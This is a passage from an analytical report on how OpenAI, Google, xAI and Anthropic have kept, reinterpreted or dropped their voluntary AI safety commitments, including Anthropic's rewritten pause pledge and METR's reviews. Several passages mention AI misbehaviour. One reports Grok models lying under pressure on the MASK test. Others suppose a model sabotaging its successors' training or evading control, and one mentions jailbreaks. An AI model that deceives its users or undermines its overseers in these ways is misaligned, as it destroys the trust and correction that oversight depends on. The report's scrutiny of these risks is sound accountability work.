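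This is best classed as a reinterpretation. If the critics are right that the words plainly covered the model, it was also a breach, and possibly a violation of California's SB 53. The state attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned in July 2026 whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", the kind of use the disputed safeguards are supposed to make safe.

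### Google's Deep Think update

Gallagher quotes Google's safety framework, which promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer about hard problems. Google called the update "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

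The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's use of this comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because Gemini 3 Pro is the ordinary model. Google's Japanese announcement of Gemini 3, *Gemini 3 による知性の新時代*, reports that the previous version of Deep Think scored 45.1 percent on an ARC-AGI test when allowed to run code. The new score is still nearly double that, an increase that is hard to call anything but material.

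The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model, but the evidence is mostly the timing.

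Google's first reply reinterpreted its promise by treating a large upgrade as part of a model it had already tested. This departed from its earlier practice, since Google had given the previous generation's Deep Think its own safety review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, as The Decoder reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google ran the additional tests before the launch. If it did, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the update and failed only to show the results.

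Google has also published safety information late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Google had said on 2 April that a card was coming, but had not published it a week later. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch that year.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

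On 20 August 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test in which evaluators ask a model a question neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. The model counts as dishonest if its answer under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe.

Six days later xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), a safety report on a new coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the limit had no exception for coding models, and xAI also acknowledged there that the model could serve as a general chatbot. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, which can act on a computer instead of only answering questions.

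xAI did not invoke its exception for releases whose benefits outweigh their risks. That exception might have covered the model on a generous reading, although the example xAI had given was a release to certain trusted parties, and it was selling this model to businesses and through partner companies. The most natural conclusion is that xAI broke its promise.

The breach may not have made the world much less safe. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", so passing it would not have been very reassuring. xAI thought its safety training might have contributed to the high rate by teaching the model to answer every request that was not clearly prohibited.

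Some later models had rates just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a rate of 47 percent for Grok 4 Fast when it reasoned before answering, but 63 percent when it did not. Gallagher gives 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI may have started aiming for the limit, though two results are too few to show it.

xAI (2025) kept the limit in the framework it issued that December to comply with SB 53. xAI (2026) then removed it in a new version that took effect on 30 June. The new text also has no trace of an earlier rule that models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. So the company first broke its promise and later rewrote it, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove a breach of the new version.

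### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a military project, Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance tools that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles, deleting the list of applications it would not pursue and promising instead to use human oversight and to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

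In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google announced the new principles openly, so nobody could accuse it of breaking the old ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

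### How reliable the audits are

Audits of this kind are better at assessing documents than conduct. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A company could raise its SaferAI score by writing a better framework, even if it then ignored that framework.

The two kinds of audit also reward opposite behaviour. Scoring exercises give companies no credit for what they do not disclose, while watchdogs that look for breaches mostly catch companies that disclose a lot. The public knows that xAI missed its target only because the company set one and published the 71.9 percent figure. Neither kind of audit alone gives a fair picture of which labs keep their word.

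Many of the scores depend on judgement. The index's reviewers could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. A small difference in the average can also change an overall grade. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the index lists its grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

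Several of the auditors also campaign for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

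People who want stronger laws have a reason to see violations, and the companies have an obvious reason not to. These motives matter little for facts that anyone can check, such as xAI's test result, but they matter more for questions like whether OpenAI's wording was ambiguous.

A weaker promise does not always lead to weaker practice. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own, but Constantin reported that it delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve safeguards and security. xAI had a precise promise in August 2025 and released the model anyway. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company changes its framework without listing and justifying the changes, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. Weakening a promise is still a loss, because it removes a standard that others could have used to judge the lab's later decisions.

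### Whether competition is the cause

None of these audits tests whether competitive pressure causes labs to weaken or break their promises. The study of the White House commitments comes closest to having useful data, because it compares many companies. Its six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which compete fiercely. But these companies also signed first, belong to an industry group that works on AI safety, and can afford to publish more about what they do. Any of these could explain their high scores, so the study doesn't show that competition is good for safety.

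Gallagher names competition as the cause. Her best evidence is that people at Anthropic have publicly described the pressure. Google also cited competition to explain why it dropped its weapons pledge. These statements deserve some weight, but a company that has given up a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, because that sounds better than saying it wanted the revenue.

The three disputes have other plausible explanations. OpenAI had written an unclear rule and had no good test for one of the abilities involved. xAI's limit was less than a week old when the company reported the result that exceeded it, so staff had probably never practised holding back a model that failed. This fits the prediction that promises without a working routine fail when a lab first needs them. Google may have considered Deep Think a feature rather than a new model.

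Nolan notes that GPT-5.3-Codex was part of OpenAI's attempt to regain the lead in AI coding, which gave the company a motive to release it quickly. But leading labs are nearly always trying to gain or keep a lead, so that motive cannot explain why they keep some promises and not others.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares labs' voluntary commitments with five other ways of governing AI, such as the EU's AI Act. Rost warns that six cases can reveal patterns but not causes. The voluntary commitments had the weakest design and also covered some of the most capable systems, so he could not separate the effects of design from those of capability.

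A better test would compare releases made under more and less competitive pressure. A researcher could list every major release by the leading labs, record whether a rival had launched a stronger model in the previous month, and only then check whether the lab had published its promised safety tests on time. In an invented example, labs might be on time for 12 of 20 releases under pressure and 16 of 20 others. Even if pressure had no effect, a gap that large would appear more than one time in five. The researcher would therefore need several years of releases, and would have to account for other reasons labs might have become more or less careful over that time.

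## Anthropic: a pause promise rewritten, sales delayed and refused

Anthropic publishes a log of changes with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so outsiders can see how one promise changed over three years of growing commercial pressure. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and releasing dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, knowing it could lose far more than one contract.

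### The pause promise and its exception

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for 2023 models, and ASL-3 gave stronger protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

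Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes in some detail what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any new model that became as capable as the one it could not yet protect. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, but promised to write procedures for a training pause and run exercises.

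The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that posed a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

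The wider clause could apply in ordinary competition, since any lab in a close race may have a less careful rival. But the clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was firm. Anthropic replaced the whole arrangement without invoking the clause.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions in under three years.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
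|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; requires full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause promise; adds regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
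| 3.1 | April 2026 | Rewords the research threshold; says the company may still consider pausing |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; requires the company to disclose that it has redacted a report |

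Some revisions made the policy stricter, and others had sensible technical reasons. For instance, Anthropic found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

The May 2025 revision looks more like a retreat. It took effect the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers it covered. The new text also excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic argued that someone trying to make a weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That may be right, but the company narrowed its standard just as the standard was about to apply. The theories of business strengths predict this kind of rewriting,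 including that a lab would promise protection against fewer kinds of attackers.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading lab should do. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. The old policy also required protection against theft by well-equipped states at higher capability levels, which the new version recommends for the whole industry instead. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations alone, because a lab that paused while others continued would leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

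Anthropic (2026) also blamed inadequate tests and a shift in US politics. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. The company said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Outsiders would have found this much harder to detect than an open rewrite.

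Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to publish two kinds of document. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for safety work. Anthropic will grade its progress in public, but calls the goals "not hard commitments". The policy's list of governance commitments no longer includes the promise to rehearse a training pause.

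An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay a model, given what competitors are doing. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for AI-accelerated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Under a third provision, Anthropic should match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is similar, but it does not have to delay.

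Neither promise of delay covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that most worries people who write about AI races. If Anthropic had four close competitors, each with an independent 70 percent chance of demonstrating strong safety, all four would do so only 24 percent of the time. The old policy started from strict safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if rivals were careless. As Williams and Freund explain, the new one starts from weaker safeguards and has Anthropic strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic used to have to justify going ahead, but now it doesn't have to stop without evidence about other companies.

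### A separate document for the law

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect less than two months after California's SB 53 did. Anthropic had by then written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. In the RSP, Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statute's definition.

Anthropic has practical reasons for having two documents. California, New York and the European Union have different requirements, and Anthropic says it wants the RSP to focus on the most severe risks. A legal document also has to use the law's definitions, which can change while the company's plans stay the same.

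The division probably also makes the RSP, the better-known document, less legally binding. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, then breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP may not violate that requirement. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk could still apply. To know which of Anthropic's promises a court might enforce, a reader has to compare the two documents.

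### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defended it in a long essay on the day it appeared. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the company's success. But his essay includes details that a public relations department would have left out.

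Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its demands were difficult but achievable. His best example is protection against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. To stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with weapons, Anthropic had to build classifiers, smaller models that check questions and answers. Engineers had to run them on every system that served customers, keep the cost down, deal with complaints from honest users and persuade partner companies to use them too. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes they would not have achieved the same result without a published requirement and an executive responsible for meeting it.

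He is less sure that the effort was worthwhile. He also thinks the policy drew attention toward protecting model weights and away from dull, general improvements in security. Managers could see whether they had met the requirement on weights, but nobody had promised the public anything about general security. Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work predicts this pattern.

Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the higher thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves. Staff did not know where to begin, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready, because any other finding could have badly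 damaged the company. He says he does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

This is unusually direct evidence that a stopping commitment can distort the tests meant to trigger it. Karnofsky concludes that Anthropic was right to remove the commitment, since people can describe a risk more honestly when the description does not threaten the company. One could also conclude that the people judging the tests should not work for the company. Anthropic has partly accepted this by inviting outside reviewers, but they only advise and comment, and the chief executive still makes most decisions.

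Karnofsky also argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would not have raised the alarm. Anthropic would have had to stop when it could no longer rule out a danger, long before it could convince anyone else that the danger was real. He expected other developers to treat the pause as an opportunity and policymakers to think Anthropic was crying wolf. He did not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he did not want the company to commit to one in advance.

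### Replies from people who relied on the promise

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Others said people had chosen jobs partly because of the policy. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

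The policy's text supports both sides. It always let the board make changes and, from 2024, had a broad escape clause. But the executive summary of version 2.2 called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A recruit who read that sentence and missed the footnote had read the sentence correctly. The company benefited from having the policy read as a firm promise while it was hiring and while lawmakers were deciding whether to regulate, and it dropped the promise when keeping it would soon have hurt the company. Kydland and Prescott's model of time inconsistency has the same sequence.

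Other critics attacked Karnofsky's argument about consensus. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments to act by setting thresholds, and now reported that this had not worked. The critics replied that the company had never made the kind of public sacrifice that might have persuaded anyone. The objection is fair, because Anthropic cannot know that such a step would have failed. Still, governments showed little interest in acting in early 2026, and a company that paused would have been gambling heavily on changing their minds.

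Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewritten promise but became more positive after studying the details. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the text and later invoke the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that it was adding little to the total risk even when this was untrue. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They value the Risk Reports because no other leading lab explained in a structured way why it was proceeding, or covered models that only its own staff used.

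They also complained that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In their view, it could also have made easy promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They were not very worried about the loss of the pause, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. This suggests that the old promise gave informed observers little protection.

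Williams and Freund feared that other companies would treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Four months later, xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework, although there is no direct evidence that Anthropic's decision influenced xAI.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons concern what customers or thieves might do with a model, while its threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns the company's own use of its models to help build better AI. This threshold is the hardest test of the policy because a safeguard that slowed that work would affect every later model.

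Version 2.2 had two levels for research. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written argument that it had made the risks from a model with its own goals acceptably low. A model would reach the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The policy measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in training methods. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms gave a further factor of 2.8, and improvements after the main training run gave about 3, which multiply to roughly 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which the policy rounded to 1,000. Both projected and observed increases counted.

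Version 3.0 removed the lower level and kept a single threshold: two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. This mattered because the lower level would have applied first, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds. The new version also turned the argument that the risks were acceptable into a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic might partly include in its own Risk Reports.

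Anthropic then changed the definition twice more. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, whichever is faster. If the expected rate were 10 points a year on some index and the fastest past rate were 13, progress would have to reach 26 points a year.

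In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that progress would not meet the threshold if it stayed steady only because AI's help made up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that there would be no strong reason to expect an acceleration in that case. This is coherent, because the threshold is meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself. However, a lab in this position would already depend heavily on AI to do its research, which brings other dangers, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successors. Anthropic covers this danger under a separate threshold.

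### METR's reviews and the redactions

Anthropic gave METR access to internal information so that METR could check the company's conclusions about research. METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

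In the public version of its second report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

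In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, yet under the policy it decides whether extra duties apply. The public wording made an uncertain judgement about a close case sound like a clear result.

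This counts against Karnofsky's argument that reports would be more honest once the pause was gone. The penalty for crossing the threshold was much smaller in August than under the old policy, but the public version still sounded more reassuring than the private one. Anthropic had other reasons for caution, including its coming share sale and real doubt about how to measure progress. Even so, removing the pause left some incentives to stay below the threshold.

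METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each generation of AI builds a better one, less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

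The range is wider than it may appear because progress compounds. The old policy's baseline was a 35-fold increase in effective compute a year. Progress 1.3 times as fast would mean about a 100-fold increase a year, twice as fast about 1,200-fold, and three times as fast about 43,000-fold. METR used a later baseline, so these figures only illustrate the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, the estimate was the judgement of most of the METR staff involved, and it concerned well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

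Outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's article, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developments". This is a sound safety reason, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would help everyone to speed up. But a company protecting its most valuable trade secrets would make the same redactions.

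METR kept some protection against misuse of this right. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, say whether its findings depended on that material, and freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has conclusions that Anthropic did not control, but has to take most of the reasoning behind them on trust. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

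### What crossing the threshold required

On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and on 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold.

The evidence for Karnofsky's argument is stronger here than in August. A few days before selling shares, and with no pause at stake, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its most demanding threshold. But securities law could also explain the announcement. Companies can face expensive lawsuits if a prospectus misleads investors, and METR had just reported publicly that progress had roughly doubled, so staying silent might have been riskier than speaking. Investors may not have considered the news bad either, since it suggested that Anthropic's main business plan was working.

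Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold requires work and disclosure but no automatic halt. Anthropic must fund ambitious research into security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must assess its models' behaviour systematically, and its own testers must become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to find them. If Anthropic withholds important evidence from a Risk Report on such models, at least one outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic had practised this through METR's reviews before it became compulsory.

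Version 2.2 would have required much more at the higher research level, including security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Karnofsky had judged this impossible within about two years without something close to a pause. If he was right, Anthropic would have had to halt, invoke its escape clause or argue that the definition did not apply in November 2026. It avoided that choice by rewriting the policy nine months earlier. This case fits the prediction that labs rewrite stopping commitments before they bind better than any other in the industry.

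Anthropic has still shown some restraint. Its delay to the next training run and its 14-day wait before using new models for research went beyond what the RSP clearly required. The appendix would require a delay only if Anthropic were well ahead or all its rivals were demonstrably careful, and neither would be easy to establish when US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic now relies on its leaders to decide such matters case by case, and although they may decide well, nobody can hold them to a particular decision in advance.

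### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to put a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do serious damage with it. Anthropic instead set up a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including large technology companies, access to the model so that they could repair their systems first. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

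On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two months, which is a long time for a company that depends heavily on its newest models.

The restriction could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars or very little, and the company's published figures don't show which. They imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and about $11.5 billion in the second, when the restriction applied. Customers could still buy other Claude models, and some may have chosen Anthropic because of the publicity. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the company may not have had enough chips to serve a large and expensive model to everyone.

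The RSP also did not clearly require the delay. In version 2.2, Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch and said it would consider limiting access to models that were good at them. It removed this passage in version 3.0, two months before the Mythos decision, and the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. So the case shows that Anthropic would delay sales for safety, but it is little evidence of whether the company keeps promises under pressure.

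Outside evidence suggests the concern was partly justified. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The lead also meant the delay cost less in lost sales, because customers could not buy an equivalent elsewhere.

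### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to supply the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million, but it did not allow customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and threatened otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government had previously used against foreign firms.

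Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough to control such weapons and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

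The contract was worth at most about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. The designation was a much bigger threat, because defence contractors are also large business customers and might have had to stop using Claude for military work. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked many of those actions. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, which left the company excluded from Pentagon contracts while the case continued.

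Unlike the Mythos decision, this was a clear case of keeping a stated limit under pressure. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, and it could have reinterpreted its rules by accepting the Pentagon's assurance that the law already prohibited the worst uses. The company later grew, but the decision is just as informative, because nobody could have been confident of that growth in February.

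### Other explanations for the costly decisions

Reputation could partly explain Anthropic's behaviour. After the refusal, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and many AI researchers supported the company. But Anthropic earns far more from businesses than from app users, and businesses had reason to fear a supplier in conflict with the government. The effect on recruitment and retention may have been more valuable, since some staff had joined because they cared about such limits and might have left if Anthropic had abandoned them.

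Liability explains Mythos better than it explains the Pentagon dispute. If criminals had used a newly released model to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and demands for regulation just before its share sale. It would have been harder to sue the company over a military operation that the government considered lawful. A lead over rivals also explains Mythos much better, because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic at the Pentagon immediately.

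A sincere concern about harm explains both decisions well, and no single commercial motive does. That concern is also consistent with version 3.0 if Anthropic's leaders believe that falling behind would make the world less safe. But this belief can justify almost any decision to continue. It also favours the company's growth, so it deserves more scrutiny than a belief that costs its holders money.

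Both refusals affected sales but not training. Anthropic can replace a lost customer, but if it stops training, it may fall behind its rivals and lose the influence it considers part of its mission. It may therefore be much firmer about who uses its models than about how quickly it builds them. The delay to its next training run is the main evidence against this. That delay will be a stronger test if the safeguards are still not ready in January and a rival has released a better model by then.

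## OpenAI: a compute pledge, a halted training run and dismissed researchers

Anthropic's costliest decisions limited whom it sold to, while OpenAI's most famous promise and its clearest act of restraint both concerned the computing power for its next models. A lab has more reason to protect that computing power than any single sale.

### The pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

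The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by that month. If that compute came to 100 units, the pledge was worth 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the share for this research would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent by the fourth. OpenAI gave no yearly schedule and did not explain how it would count the compute, so a team that received little in its first year could not prove that the company had broken the pledge.

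In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount of compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

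OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reports that weeks later Altman announced a Safety and Security Committee, which he would lead, and describes it as having the same charge as the team. But the committee's job was to make recommendations on safety decisions across the company, which takes hardly any compute, whereas Superalignment had run experiments. VentureBeat reports that many of the committee's members already sat on OpenAI's board, and that the company announced the committee along with the news that it had begun training its next frontier model.

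Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do. That summer the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators that the pledge had always applied to safety work across the whole company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's research as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet the pledge without devoting any more chips to the problem the new team was set up to solve.

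Kwon's version was more generous in one respect, because he spoke of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, with no July 2023 cut-off. But he had reinterpreted the pledge, which made it harder to check. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its original promise.

The case fits the prediction that a separate safety unit loses out when resources are scarce, as advanced chips were in 2023 and 2024. But the team may also have struggled to get chips because its leader, Sutskever, had voted with other board members in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Such a conflict might have had the same effect at any company, even one facing little competition.

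### The provision on competitors' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admit that it is lowering them, keep them stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

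The condition about overall risk gets easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 5 percent chance a year of a serious attack, and OpenAI could release a similar model with weaker safeguards that would raise the chance to 5.5 percent. OpenAI might reasonably call the extra half a percentage point small. If four other labs reasoned the same way and each added as much, the chance would reach 7.5 percent. The duty to stay ahead of the careless rival also requires little. If the rival's safeguards stop half of attempted misuse, OpenAI could meet it with safeguards that stop 55 percent.

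OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the conditions hold. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The leaders who would assess a rival's release are therefore also responsible for how OpenAI competes with it.

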